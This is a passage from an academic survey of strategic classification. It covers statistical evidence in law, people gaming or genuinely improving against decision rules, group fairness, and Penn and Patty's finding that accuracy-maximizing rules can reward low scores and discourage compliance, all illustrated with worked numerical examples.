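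This shows that excluding statistics doesn't have to reduce accuracy when there are more strong cases than the authorities can punish. When a court must decide every case, as the designer does in Penn's example, excluding them can still reduce accuracy substantially. The argument about incentives applies in both situations, because it gives a reason to exclude statistics even if some accuracy is lost.

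### When conduct changes the statistics

John's choice hardly affects the percentage of gatecrashers, but in other cases a person's choice can determine whether statistics are ever used against them. Enoch and colleagues note that some crimes won't happen unless a particular person commits them. If the only heir to a fortune decides not to poison their uncle, there is no murder and no trial at which a prosecutor could cite statistics about heirs. Such evidence therefore weakens the incentive to obey the law much less. The same reasoning may explain why courts readily accept evidence of motive, which is also settled before the crime.

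The case for excluding statistical evidence is even weaker for companies. In another standard example, an unidentified bus causes harm in an area where the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses. If courts make Blue Bus pay for every such accident, it saves the full cost of each one its own drivers avoid, so it has a strong incentive to be careful. Its smaller rival never pays for an unidentified bus, so it lacks that incentive. If courts instead made no one pay, neither company would have it.

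In *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021) argue that both Enoch and colleagues and a later article on the same subject, Enoch and Fisher's *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, misjudge the incentives in some important ways. They think the incentive-based case for statistical evidence is much better in lawsuits over toxic substances. Suppose a factory's emissions raise the number of people who get a certain disease from 10 a year to 15, and nobody can tell which patients the factory harmed. For each patient, the odds are two to one that something else caused the illness. If each patient must show that the factory was more likely than not to blame, they will all lose and the factory will pay nothing. If the factory had to pay a third of each patient's losses, it would pay the equivalent of five patients' losses, which is the harm it caused. The disease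 rate is a trace of the factory's conduct because the emissions raised it.

Excluding statistics can also do victims a serious injustice when individual evidence is unavailable. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, uses lawsuits over pharmaceutical and industrial negligence to argue that courts should sometimes impose liability based on statistics alone.

### Using records to decide where to look

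Records can also guide the search for traces without affecting the verdict. When Jung and colleagues add policing to their model, the police choose how often to inspect each group to maximize successful inspections. The adjudicator can punish only people the police have inspected. Predictions can therefore influence who is inspected, but the verdict still depends on a signal of what the person did.

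In such a system, the incentive to comply is the chance of inspection multiplied by the gap among people who are inspected. Suppose inspectors check one agent in ten in Penn's example, apply the cut at 0.5, and let everyone else keep the reward. The incentive is then 0.1 × 0.383, or about 0.038, which is small but more than five times the incentive from combining a 95% record with the score. If inspectors check agents with bad records three times as often, the incentive for those agents rises to 0.115, but their chance of wrongly losing the reward when they comply also rises, from 3% to 9%.

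## When honest candidates fail because others game

People can change many of the features a rule uses, though not their past convictions. Parents can buy books before a school counts them, and borrowers can open extra credit lines to raise their credit scores. Such changes are pure gaming if the label is fixed, but if people choose the label, gaming also competes with compliance. The standard defense is to expect gaming and demand a higher score. This can restore accuracy, but some qualified candidates then fail unless they game too.

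### Raising the cut

In Hardt and colleagues' game, a player called Jury publishes a rule, and candidates may then give up some utility to change the features that Jury will see. Acceptance is worth 2 more units of utility than rejection, so a candidate will give up anything less than 2 to get accepted.

Their efficient method works for what they call separable costs. In the simplest case, every state has a price, and moving to a more expensive state costs the difference. A household with 50 books that wants to look like one with 100 has to buy 50 more. Each candidate moves to the cheapest state that Jury accepts, if the move is worth the cost, so Jury loses nothing by also accepting every more expensive state. So no rule can do better than a single price cutoff. Jury finds the cutoff that best separates the candidates' original states and raises it by the amount that candidates will pay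 to move.

Hardt and colleagues tried this on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers lose revenue by deleting a link or a phone number but lose almost nothing by adding words. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were partly wrong. However, they simulated the gaming and had every author respond optimally.

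Real candidates differ in whether they game. Suppose a school gives candidates scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those who score 0.5 or above without gaming are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 and raising the score costs 5 per unit, so candidates will raise it by up to 0.2. With the cutoff at 0.5, every unqualified candidate between 0.3 and 0.5 games and gets in, so the school wrongly accepts 20% of all candidates. With the cutoff at 0.7, unqualified candidates would have to raise their scores by more than 0.2, so they don't game. Qualified candidates between 0.5 and 0.7 can still reach the cutoff by gaming, and if they all do, the school makes no errors.

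Those candidates make up 40% of qualified candidates, and they pass only by gaming. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves the share of all candidates who game at 20% and their total spending unchanged, but the gamers are now all qualified instead of all unqualified.

Now suppose that a share h of candidates never game, because they object to it or don't know how. The school has no audits to check how anyone got their score, so it must treat everyone alike. At a cut t between 0.5 and 0.7, it wrongly rejects honest candidates with scores between 0.5 and t, and wrongly accepts gamers whose original scores were between t − 0.2 and 0.5. The share of errors is

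h(t − 0.5) + (1 − h)(0.7 − t).

Raising the cut adds errors in proportion to h and removes them in proportion to 1 − h. The most accurate cut is therefore 0.7 when honest candidates are a minority and 0.5 when they are a majority.

If 30% of candidates are honest, the cut at 0.7 has an error rate of 6%, compared with 14% for the cut at 0.5. The errors at 0.7 all come from turning away 40% of the honest, qualified candidates. The school turns away none of the qualified gamers. A candidate with a score of 0.6 can give up 0.5 to game and get a place worth 1, or stay honest and get nothing. With the cut at 0.5, the same candidate would have no reason to game. If the higher cut leads honest, qualified candidates to start gaming, the school's error rate falls from 6% towards zero.

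### What qualified candidates pay

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define a rule's social burden as the average amount that a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, whether or not the person spends it. They assume that people must always spend something to move to a state with better odds of being qualified, and nothing to move to a worse one. They prove that, under these assumptions, any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also imposes a higher burden.

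In the school example, the burden is zero with the cut at 0.5, 0.05 at 0.6, and 0.2 at 0.7, which is a fifth of what acceptance is worth. If everyone who gains by gaming does it, raising the cut from 0.5 to 0.6 removes half of the errors with only a quarter of the burden of raising it to 0.7. Milli and colleagues recommend a cut in between for cases such as disaster relief, where gaming diverts scarce aid but the people who need help are least able to prove it.

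The school may also end up with a lower cut if it can't commit to one in advance. Milli and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, in which neither side would gain by changing its behavior alone. In their model these equilibria form a range of cuts, with the one a designer who commits in advance would choose at the top. In the school example the range runs from 0.6 to 0.7. With the cut at 0.6, everyone who started between 0.4 and 0.6 presents a score of exactly 0.6. Half of them are qualified, so the school is only just willing to accept them.

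Milli and colleagues also doubt that people respond optimally from the first day. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's recommendations. Since such knowledge spreads slowly, they suggest raising the cutoff gradually. In the school example, a designer who cared only about accuracy would instead raise it all at once, on the day gamers became the majority.

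### Groups that can't game equally well

Milli and colleagues consider two reasons the burden may also fall unevenly on different groups. First, qualified members of one group may start with lower scores. For example, spelling mistakes in a job application may be a sign of carelessness, but a careful applicant who isn't a native speaker may make them too. Second, one group may find it harder to raise its scores. In the second case, raising the cutoff widens the gap between the groups' burdens. The same is true in the first case under a further condition, which many common cost functions meet.

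Milli and colleagues checked the first case on 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, which is the condition the theorem requires. A lender that raised its cutoff score to guard against gaming would thus put a larger extra burden on Black borrowers who were going to repay. The scores are real, but the researchers had to assume how hard it is to raise one.

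*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) examines who gets misclassified when gaming costs one group more than the other and the designer must apply the same rule to both. Suppose half of the school's candidates can afford test preparation and pay 5 per unit as before, while the other half pay 10 and so can raise their scores by only 0.1. The right cut is 0.7 for the first group and 0.6 for the second. With a cut of 0.65, the school wrongly accepts candidates from the first group who started between 0.45 and 0.5, and wrongly rejects candidates from the second who started between 0.5 and 0.55.

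Hu and colleagues prove that, whatever weights the designer gives to the two kinds of error, the best rule never wrongly rejects anyone from the group with lower costs and never wrongly accepts anyone from the group with higher costs. Hardt and colleagues proved that a designer can come arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy, but that guarantee doesn't carry over to groups with different costs. Some errors remain even if the designer knows those costs, because the same rule has to serve both groups. The honest candidates in the earlier example are an extreme case of this problem, since they behave like a group for which gaming is never worth the cost.

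Hu and colleagues found that helping the group with higher costs, an obvious remedy, can backfire. In one of their examples, the true standard is 0.4 for the advantaged group and 0.3 for the disadvantaged group, because the disadvantaged group's scores understate its ability. Without a subsidy, the designer sets the cut at about 0.40, which classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly but wrongly accepts some of the advantaged group. The designer then offers to pay 44% of the disadvantaged group's gaming costs, which makes it worthwhile to raise the cut to about 0.55.

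The higher cut reduces errors from 6.4% of all candidates to 2.4%, but no candidate gains from it and many lose. Disadvantaged candidates who started between 0.30 and 0.35 are qualified but now fail. One who started at 0.35 still passes, but pays 0.99 instead of 0.47 even after the subsidy, because the cut has moved so far. Advantaged candidates lose too, because they must reach the higher cut without a subsidy. Hu and colleagues point out that subsidies don't always have this effect and that a designer can avoid it by promising not to raise the cut.

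The outcome also depends on what the subsidy pays for. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models subsidies for changes that really improve a person's qualifications, while the cost of gaming stays the same. As the subsidy grows, the cost to both groups and the gap between them fall towards zero.

### When effort is real

Studying for an exam raises a student's score and, unlike buying books that nobody reads, also makes the student more qualified. The designer therefore has a reason to encourage effort that goes into activities like studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out when a rule can do this.

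In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the results and combines them into a score. Suppose a student can study or cheat, and the teacher gives only a test. An hour of studying adds 2 points and an hour of cheating adds 3. Forty minutes of cheating adds as many points as an hour of studying, so the student will cheat however the teacher grades the test.

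Now suppose the teacher sets homework too. An hour of studying adds 2 points to both the homework and the test, because they cover the same material. The student can also copy homework answers from the internet, which adds 3 points an hour to the homework and nothing to the test. Replacing an hour of studying now takes forty minutes of cheating plus forty minutes of copying, so studying is the fastest way to raise both scores, though not the fastest way to raise either one alone. If the final grade is a weighted average of the two, the student will study as long as each counts for between a third and two thirds of it.

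The general condition depends on the least effort, in any mix of activities, that the agent needs to get results at least as good as one unit of the desired effort produces. If that is less than one unit, no rule that rewards better results can induce the desired activity. Otherwise, a weighted sum of the results can. For example, if cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, then 24 minutes of each, or 48 minutes in total, would replace an hour of studying, and no such grading scheme would make the student study.

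The weights that predict knowledge best may not be the ones that induce students to study. Suppose the teacher finds that, for past students who didn't know how their grades would be computed, the most accurate forecast of knowledge puts 80% of the weight on the test. If the teacher adopts those weights, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points to the final grade and an hour of studying adds only 2. Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that the set of weights that induce particular activities can have an irregular shape, so finding the weights in it that best fit a dataset is hard in general.

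Their evaluator can reward every extra point, but a bank can only grant or refuse a loan. In *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) study such yes-or-no decisions. In their example, applicants can rearrange their spending across credit cards, which is gaming, or take a course in managing money, which makes them better borrowers. Applicants choose whichever adds most to their score per dollar. If that is the course, the bank can use the true standard without correction. If it is the card spending, raising the cutoff makes every decision correct, but the bank loses the chance to turn bad borrowers into good ones. A different set of weights might do better, but Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the rule that makes the most good loans and no bad ones is computationally intractable in general.

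### Several perfect rules

The school example shows how much accuracy can leave out when effort makes candidates more qualified. Suppose candidates still pay 5 per unit to raise their scores, but do so by learning, so anyone who reaches 0.5 is qualified.

| Cut | Errors if candidates game | Errors if candidates learn | Qualified after learning | Average cost to those already qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
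| 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0% | 60% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.2 |

If candidates learn, all three cutoffs are perfectly accurate. But the lowest one produces 200 more qualified people per 1,000 than the highest, without making those who were already qualified any worse off. A designer who wrongly expects gaming and chooses 0.7 will find no errors in the results, and so will have no reason to reconsider.

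Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, see an advantage in having several perfect rules. A designer who learns the standard from examples will normally get it slightly wrong, and reducing the error rate to 1% usually takes at least on the order of 100 examples. But if candidates can improve by 0.2, any cut between 0.5 and 0.7 has an error rate of zero, so an approximate answer is enough. They state that their error rate doesn't include the effort of people who were already qualified or the improvement that a needlessly high cut prevents.

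Attias and colleagues' results favor cautious rules. A qualified candidate whom the rule would reject can often improve a little and pass, but a rule that accepts an unqualified score can attract other candidates to it. In one of their examples, scores run from 0 to 1, and those between a quarter and three quarters are qualified, except for a single point. Candidates who start in the middle half can't move, and everyone else can move anywhere. No finite sample is likely to reveal the bad point. If the designer's rule accepts it, the outer half of the population may move there. The researchers assume the worst about where people go, so they count everyone in that half as an error. Avoiding that risk means rejecting many qualified people, and no method can get the expected error rate below 25%. In their experiments, rules that penalized false positives more heavily often started out with more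 errors, but the errors fell quickly as the researchers let rejected candidates improve more.

### When a higher score is only partly real

Most changes fall somewhere between pure gaming and certain improvement. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, assume that someone who moves to a higher score becomes as likely to be qualified as the people who already had that score. They prove that when there is a single score, the most accurate cutoff lies between the one set by ignoring people's responses and the one set by treating every response as gaming.

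They also recommend the stricter of those two when the designer can't tell how much of the effort is real. A designer who ignores responses puts the cut where a candidate is as likely as not to be qualified. Candidates below the cut then move up to it, and half of them are unqualified. With the stricter cut, the people who move reach a higher score, where they are more likely to be qualified. Those too far below to reach it were probably unqualified anyway. The stricter cut is therefore at least as accurate, but this doesn't show how many people improve.

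In the simulations, the more accurate rule did not always lead more people to improve. On American census data about income, a rule trained to allow for improvement had an error rate of 6.4%, compared with 40.6% for a standard classifier, and more people improved under it (2,310 against 1,330). On an older census dataset called Adult, the new rule also had a lower error rate (15.8% against 62.4%), but fewer people improved under it (104 against 153).

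These figures depend heavily on the assumption that a score predicts the same outcome after people change their features as it did before. Shrivastava and colleagues drew the new outcomes from a formula fitted to people who hadn't changed anything. By that formula, parents who bought a hundred unread books would have improved their child's prospects. The assumption is safer for features such as work experience than for things people can buy.

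*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can choose between gaming and improving. Gaming costs less, but improving tends to raise the score more and always makes the person qualified. Suppose that in the school example gaming now costs 0.2 and adds between 0 and 0.2 to the score, with every amount equally likely, while studying costs 0.5 and adds 0.3. Candidates less than 0.06 below the cut will game, those between 0.06 and 0.3 below it will study, and those further below will do nothing.

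A higher cutoff can thus lead people who would have gamed to study instead, because gaming would no longer be enough to pass. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates these choices sets a higher cutoff than one that doesn't. Fewer of the unqualified then game and more of the qualified do, as in the first version of the school example. If improving is not too hard, more people of both kinds also improve. If a firm equalizes outcomes between groups by lowering the cutoff for a disadvantaged group, that group's members improve less.

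One assumption behind these findings is that the scores of unqualified people cover a narrower range than the band of people who choose to improve. That assumption fails in the school example. With the cut at 0.5, 24% of candidates are unqualified people who study and 6% are unqualified people who game. Raising the cut to 0.56 ends the gaming by unqualified candidates without reducing the number who study, and the error rate falls from 5.1% to 0.9%. The error rate then stays the same until the cut passes 0.8, but unqualified candidates give up as the cut moves out of their reach. Unqualified people who study make up only 10% of candidates at 0.7, and there are none at 0.8.

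## When the most accurate rule rewards lower scores

In the running example, where agents can't game, Penn found that a designer who cares only about accuracy should reward agents who score below about −1.4 and nobody else. This rule is slightly more accurate than the best positive cut, at −0.1, which gets 79% of decisions right. Until now, the designer in this example and in the school and bank examples always rewarded high scores and only had to decide how high they should be.

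Under that rule, an agent who complies has a 0.8% chance of the reward, and one who doesn't has an 8.1% chance. The reward gap is therefore −0.073. With stakes of 5, complying loses an agent 0.36 in expected reward, on top of its private cost. The only agents who still comply are those who would gain at least 0.36 from it for reasons of their own. They make up 13% of the population, whereas 23% would comply if there were no incentive either way. Out of 1,000 agents:

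| | Reward | No reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | 1 | 132 |
| Did not comply | 70 | 797 |

The designer gets 798 decisions right, compared with 787 under the best positive cut. (Penn gives the accuracy as 0.801 because the compliance rate was rounded first. Without that rounding it is 0.798, and the ranking is the same.) In almost all of the correct decisions, the designer refuses the reward to someone who didn't comply.

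Penn and Patty give a second example with the same scores, but with stakes of 4 and costs whose mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. About 16% of these agents would comply unprompted. The best positive cut is 85% accurate and leads 91% of agents to comply. The best negative cut, which rewards scores below −1.55, is 87% accurate, but 7% of agents comply.

### Why a threshold is always enough

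These comparisons cover only rules with a single cut. A designer could also reward several separate bands of scores, or hold lotteries with different odds at different scores. Penn proved that for any rule, some positive or negative threshold rule is at least as accurate. The theorem assumes that agents choose their conduct after learning the rule, that the designer keeps to it, and that the likelihood ratio rises with the score. Rewarding everybody and rewarding nobody count as threshold rules with the cut at infinity.

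The proof compares each rule only with other rules that have the same reward gap Δ. Compliance depends on the rule only through Δ, so all of these rules produce the same compliance rate π. Since the true positive rate equals the false positive rate (FPR) plus Δ, accuracy is

π × (FPR + Δ) + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR) = πΔ + (1 − π) + (2π − 1) × FPR.

With Δ and π held fixed, only the last term can vary. If fewer than half of agents comply, accuracy falls as the false positive rate rises, so the designer should produce the chosen gap while rewarding as few non-compliers as possible. Rewarding a score with likelihood ratio L changes the gap by L − 1 for each unit it adds to the false positive rate. The designer therefore keeps that rate lowest by rewarding the lowest scores, which have the lowest likelihood ratios, if the chosen gap is negative, and the highest scores if it is positive.

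If more than half of the agents comply, accuracy rises with the false positive rate, and the same reasoning applies to the agents who are refused. The designer should refuse as few non-compliers as possible, which again means using scores from one end of the scale.

For example, all three of these rules have a gap of −0.073 in the running example, so 13% of agents comply under each of them:

| Rule | Non-compliers who get the reward | Accuracy |
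|---|---|---|
| Reward scores below −1.4 | 8% | 80% |
| Reward a random 19% of agents with scores below 0.5 | 13% | 76% |
| Reward scores below 2.4 | 99% | 13% |

Penn and Patty extend the theorem to designers who assign any values to the four cells of the confusion matrix, and to designers who can reward only a limited share of agents, such as a university with a fixed number of places. In their proof, they divide the scores into narrow bins and work out how the designer's payoff changes with the chance of reward in each bin. That change is a weighted difference between the share of compliers in the bin and the share of non-compliers, with the same weights for every bin. Because the likelihood ratio rises from bin to bin, the difference can change sign only once, so the best rule has only one cut.

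A quota can make the negative rule more attractive. In the running example, the best positive cut rewards 80% of agents and the best negative cut rewards 7%. If the designer could reward at most half of the agents, the best negative cut would still meet the quota, but every positive cut that met it would be less accurate than rewarding nobody.

### How discouraging compliance raises accuracy

Agents are easier to classify when most of them behave alike, so a population is hardest to classify when half its members comply. With the scores in the running example, no rule can get more than 69% of decisions right in such a population. A designer who can influence how agents behave therefore gains accuracy by moving the population towards either full compliance or none.

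Without an incentive, 23% of agents comply, which is closer to 0% than to 100%. Moving compliance towards 100% means getting it well past 50%, which takes a strong incentive. In Penn's example, the scores are too noisy for a classifier to provide that incentive without making many errors.

Rewarding nobody gets 773 decisions out of 1,000 right and wrongly refuses 227 compliers. The negative cut, which rewards scores below −1.4, wrongly rewards 70 non-compliers and correctly rewards one complier. It also leads 94 agents to stop complying, so refusing them is no longer a mistake. Overall, the designer gets 25 more decisions right than by rewarding nobody. This gain comes from the change in those 94 agents' behavior, not from the rule being any better at telling compliers from non-compliers.

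In their lecture slides *Algorithmic Classification*, Penn and Patty call a negative threshold the "cheapest" way to induce non-compliance. A non-complier is almost seven times as likely as a complier to score −1.4, so rewards at the bottom of the scale go almost entirely to non-compliers, and even a few of them strongly discourage compliance. Extending the rewards to higher scores soon reduces accuracy, though. Patty and Penn show that the same cut, 0.5, minimizes compliance under a negative rule and maximizes it under a positive one. Rewarding scores below 0.5 would leave only 0.4% of agents complying, but 69% of non-compliers would get the reward and accuracy would fall to 31%.

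### What higher stakes do

Raising the stakes increases compliance under a positive rule but reduces it under a negative rule, where the agent multiplies the stakes by a gap that is below zero. If the designer keeps the cut at −1.4, doubling the stakes from 5 to 10 lowers compliance from 13% to 7%. A legislator who responded to widespread non-compliance under a negative rule with heavier penalties would make the problem worse.

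However, a designer who can revise the rule may respond to higher stakes by rewarding lower scores instead of higher ones. The table shows the best cutoff for each kind of rule in the running example.

| Stakes | Accuracy of best positive cut | Compliance | Accuracy of best negative cut | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.7% | 81% | 79.8% | 13% |
| 6 | 82.0% | 86% | 81.2% | 11% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 96% | 85.6% | 6% |

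Raising the stakes from 5 to 6 makes the positive cut more accurate than the negative one. When the designer switches to it, compliance rises from 13% to 86%. If the stakes fall to 4 instead, the best negative cut is more accurate than rewarding nobody, which is more accurate than any positive cut. The reversal is therefore a danger mainly where the reward is small compared with the burden of complying. Regulators could cause it by reducing the consequences of a classification, perhaps to protect people from its errors.

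In *Algorithms, Incentives, and Democracy*, Penn and Patty (2023) found that when a score takes only two values and the stakes are large enough, a designer can bring compliance close to 0% or 100%, whichever suits its aims. They also considered a case where the people being classified vote on the stakes and the penalties fund the rewards. In equilibrium, every rule that uses the scores then leads to the compliance rate the median voter prefers, because voters can offset the designer's rule by changing the stakes.

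### Two groups with opposite incentives

A designer may be able to use a different rule for each group. The slides compare the running example's population with a second group that has the same stakes and scores but whose costs average 0.5 instead of 0.75.

| | Lower-cost group | Higher-cost group |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance without an incentive | 31% | 23% |
| Most accurate rule | Reward scores above −0.2 | Reward scores below −1.4 |
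| Compliance under that rule | 85% | 13% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 80% |

The designer pursues the same aim in both groups and achieves it almost equally well. But the gap in compliance between them grows from 8 percentage points to 72. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the groups differ greatly in character, when most of the difference comes from the rules.

An auditor who compared accuracy across the groups would find nothing wrong. Comparing error rates would reveal the problem, since 88% of compliers in the lower-cost group get the reward but only 1% of compliers in the other group do. Penn and Patty point out in their 2026 paper on fairness that equal error rates give members of both groups the same incentive if the stakes are also the same.

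Requiring a single rule for both groups would reduce accuracy only slightly here. If the groups are equally large, the most accurate common rule is a positive cut at about −0.15. It makes about six more errors per 1,000 agents than the two separate rules, and 80% of the higher-cost group comply instead of 13%. But a common rule doesn't guarantee a good incentive, because if the higher-cost group were much larger, the most accurate common rule would be a negative cut for both.

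Hu et al. and Milli et al. also found that accurate rules can treat groups very differently, but in their models each person's label is fixed. Penn and Patty consider their result potentially more serious because the designer changes what people do, not just how they present themselves.

The slides state that, for any stakes and any quality of scores, there are two cost distributions such that a designer who maximizes accuracy encourages compliance in one group and discourages it in the other. Penn and Patty likewise conclude in *Classification algorithms and social outcomes* (*American Journal of Political Science*) that this can happen even with highly accurate data, and that the designer may deliberately add randomness.

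A small example shows how that is possible. Suppose a test reports conduct correctly 99% of the time, and the reward is worth 5. No rule can make 98% of a group comply. The other 2% comply even without a reward, but gain only 0.005 by it. Rewarding everyone who passes the test is right 99% of the time. Now suppose the designer instead refuses everyone who passes and rewards a random 0.2% of those who fail. Complying now lowers a member's expected reward by about 0.01, which is more than the 0.005 gain, so the last 2% stop. Since nobody complies, the designer's only errors are the rewards it gives to about two people in 1,000, and its accuracy is 99.8%.

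This group is contrived, since its few compliers are almost indifferent. The general result shows that such groups can exist at any level of data quality, but it gives no reason to think they are common when the data are good.

Penn and Patty propose "aligned incentives" as a further test of fairness. In the journal article, a designer passes by offering different groups similar incentives, whereas in the 2026 paper the designer passes if no group complies less than it would without the rule. The second version matters because a designer can equalize groups by making both worse. In one example from that paper, 50% of one group and 84% of another would comply without the rule, and the designer wants the stakes, the error rates and the meaning of a reward to be the same for both. Because of how the groups' costs are distributed, the designer can do this only by making the stakes negative, so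 that getting the supposed reward is worse than not getting it. Compliance then falls to 16% in both groups.

### Aims that rule the reversal out

Whether a designer could ever gain from a negative cut depends on the values it puts on the four cells of the confusion matrix. According to Penn and Patty's second theorem, a negative threshold with a finite cut is never optimal if the designer meets three conditions:

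- Among agents who get the reward, it values a complier at least as much as a non-complier.
- Among agents who don't get the reward, it also values a complier at least as much as a non-complier.
- It values a correct decision at least as much as a wrong one for compliers, or for non-compliers, or for both.

Penn and Patty's commentary on the theorem states the last condition more strictly, as if the designer had to value correct decisions at least as much as wrong ones for both kinds of agent. The theorem uses "or", so it requires this for only one kind, and the proof needs no more than that. The difference matters for a designer who likes giving rewards, such as a training program that wants to enroll people whether or not they have prepared. The program values a wrong decision about a non-complier more than a correct one, but it still meets the theorem's conditions.

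| Aim | Complier rewarded | Complier refused | Non-complier rewarded | Non-complier refused | Rules out a negative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Compliance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Compliance, plus 0.5 per reward | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Precision of at least p | 1 − p | 0 | −p | 0 | Yes |
| Refusals, worth double for non-compliers | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | No |

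The proof uses a hypothetical case in which a negative cut leaves the compliance rate at its unprompted level and each group's chance of reward unchanged. A designer who meets the first two conditions would prefer this to the real outcome, in which fewer agents comply. But in the hypothetical case, the designer is rewarding the agents least likely to have complied. Unless the designer prefers mistakes about both kinds of agent, it would do at least as well by rewarding everybody or nobody.

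Accuracy fails the second condition. A designer that maximizes accuracy gets credit for refusing a non-complier but none for refusing a complier, so when it expects to refuse someone, it prefers that the person not comply. A traffic authority that collects fines could have values like those in the last row, which fail for the same reason. Penn and Patty give an example with those values in which the best rule rewards low scores. The designer gains nothing from the rewards themselves, but uses them so that fewer people comply and it can refuse more non-compliers.

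They also show, with one such example for each condition, that dropping any of the three makes a reversal possible but not inevitable. In an example from the slides where scores are much clearer, a designer who gets an extra half point for every refusal simply sets a more lenient positive cut than one who wants only accuracy. Leniency weakens the incentive to comply, so compliance falls from 98% to 96%, leaving more non-compliers to refuse. Everyone being classified is better off on average, because non-compliers now have about a one in ten chance of the reward.

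### Precision instead of accuracy

Penn and Patty suggest precision as an alternative, meaning the share of rewarded agents who complied. A designer with this aim chooses a standard p and wants to reward an agent only if the chance that the agent complied is above p. The values in the table fit this aim because a reward raises the designer's payoff, on average, only if that chance is above p.

With p at 50%, this looks like accuracy under another name. If conduct is fixed, the two aims do lead to the same rule. They differ only when agents respond, because accuracy can be written as

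[π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR] + (1 − π),

where TPR is the true positive rate. The part in brackets is the precision aim at p = 50%, multiplied by two. The last term is the share of agents who don't comply. It is a constant if conduct is fixed, but a designer who can influence conduct can raise accuracy by raising that share.

In the running example, a designer who aims for 50% precision puts a positive cut at about 0.13. About 85% of agents comply, and 77% of decisions are correct. Compared with the most accurate rule, the designer gives up less than three percentage points of accuracy, and more than six times as many agents comply.

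Meeting the three conditions rules out a reversed incentive but not a weak one. Suppose costs averaged 2.5 instead of 0.75. The cut at 0.5 would still persuade 28% of agents to comply, but most of the agents it rewarded would be non-compliers. A designer who aims for 50% precision would do best with a cut so high that almost nobody gets the reward. That cut wouldn't discourage anyone from complying, but only 0.6% of agents would comply.

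A designer can instead keep accuracy as its aim and add some value for each agent who complies. To meet the second condition, the designer must value a complier at least as much as a correct decision. That rules out a reversal whatever the costs and scores, but a much smaller value is often enough. In the running example, a positive cut becomes the better choice once a complier is worth about a sixtieth of a correct decision, and in Penn and Patty's example with stakes of 4, the figure is about a fiftieth. Most organizations that set rules for taxes, loans or benefits presumably value compliance more than that.

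### How much the designer has to know

The case for the negative cut is sensitive to the average cost of compliance. If that average were below about 0.71 in the running example, instead of 0.75, a positive cut would be the most accurate rule. A designer who slightly overestimated the average could choose a negative cut when a positive one would be more accurate. For example, if the true average were 0.7, the negative cut and the best positive cut would both be about 79% accurate, but 14% of agents would comply under the negative cut, compared with 82% under the positive one.

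Penn assumes that the designer knows the distribution of costs exactly, although each agent's own cost is private. In practice, a designer would have to estimate that distribution by watching how conduct changes as the stakes or the rule change. The designer would also have to find out who complied, which nobody in the basic model learns. Even with that information, the 1.1-point difference between the best negative and positive cuts is hard to detect. A designer comparing the two by counting errors would need to learn the true conduct of about 20,000 agents under each rule to have an 80% chance of finding a difference at the 5% significance level.

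An organization is therefore unlikely to arrive at such a rule by carefully maximizing accuracy. The example is better evidence about the aim of maximizing accuracy than about current practice. It shows that two rules can have almost the same measured accuracy but opposite effects on conduct, so that measure gives a designer almost no reason to avoid the harmful one.

Suppose half of the agents don't know about the rule and act as they would without an incentive. With the same cuts as before, the accuracy of the negative rule falls from 80% to 76%. The accuracy of the positive rule, which encourages compliance, falls further, from 79% to 67%. Rewarding nobody is then the most accurate of the three options, at 77%.

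*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* criticizes the standard assumption that agents are rational and fully informed, because that assumption implies sudden jumps in how a population responds to a rule, which researchers often don't observe. The objection has less force against Penn's model, where scores are noisy and costs vary smoothly, so moving the cut slightly changes compliance only slightly. But the designer may switch abruptly from one kind of rule to the other after a small change in costs or stakes.

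The label has to be the agent's own choice, so Penn and Patty think the model suits tax compliance, following regulations and eligibility for benefits, but not criminal history or medical diagnoses.

Many organizations couldn't openly adopt a negative cut because it violates what Penn calls score monotonicity, the principle that stronger evidence of compliance should never reduce a person's chance of the reward. She notes that in law, such a rule can look like arbitrary discrimination. But banning negative cuts wouldn't make accuracy a safe aim. If costs in the running example averaged 0.8, rewarding nobody would satisfy score monotonicity and be more accurate than any positive cut. Only 21% of agents would then comply, while a cut at 0.5 could persuade 87% to do so. A lender that turned down everyone in a poor district would be using this kind of rule, and it would attract much less suspicion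 than a lender that favored bad credit scores.

Finally, Penn's theorem assumes that agents can influence their scores only by complying or not. This is less plausible when low scores earn the reward, because people can often lower their scores without effort. A student who has studied can still answer every question wrong. If everyone could do this, compliers and non-compliers would be equally likely to get the reward, and the rule would neither discourage compliance nor classify people accurately.

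## When the most accurate rule rewards cheating

When agents who choose their own labels can also cheat, the most accurate rule may need two cuts instead of one. A designer who cares only about accuracy may want either more or less cheating.

### Comply, cheat or do nothing

Cheating costs each agent a fraction κ of what compliance would cost that agent. Write P₁ for the chance of the reward if the agent complies, Q if the agent cheats, and P₀ if the agent does nothing. Comparing the options in pairs gives three conditions:

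- Complying beats doing nothing if c ≤ r(P₁ − P₀), as before.
- Complying beats cheating if c ≤ r(P₁ − Q)/(1 − κ), because a cheat saves only the fraction 1 − κ of the cost.
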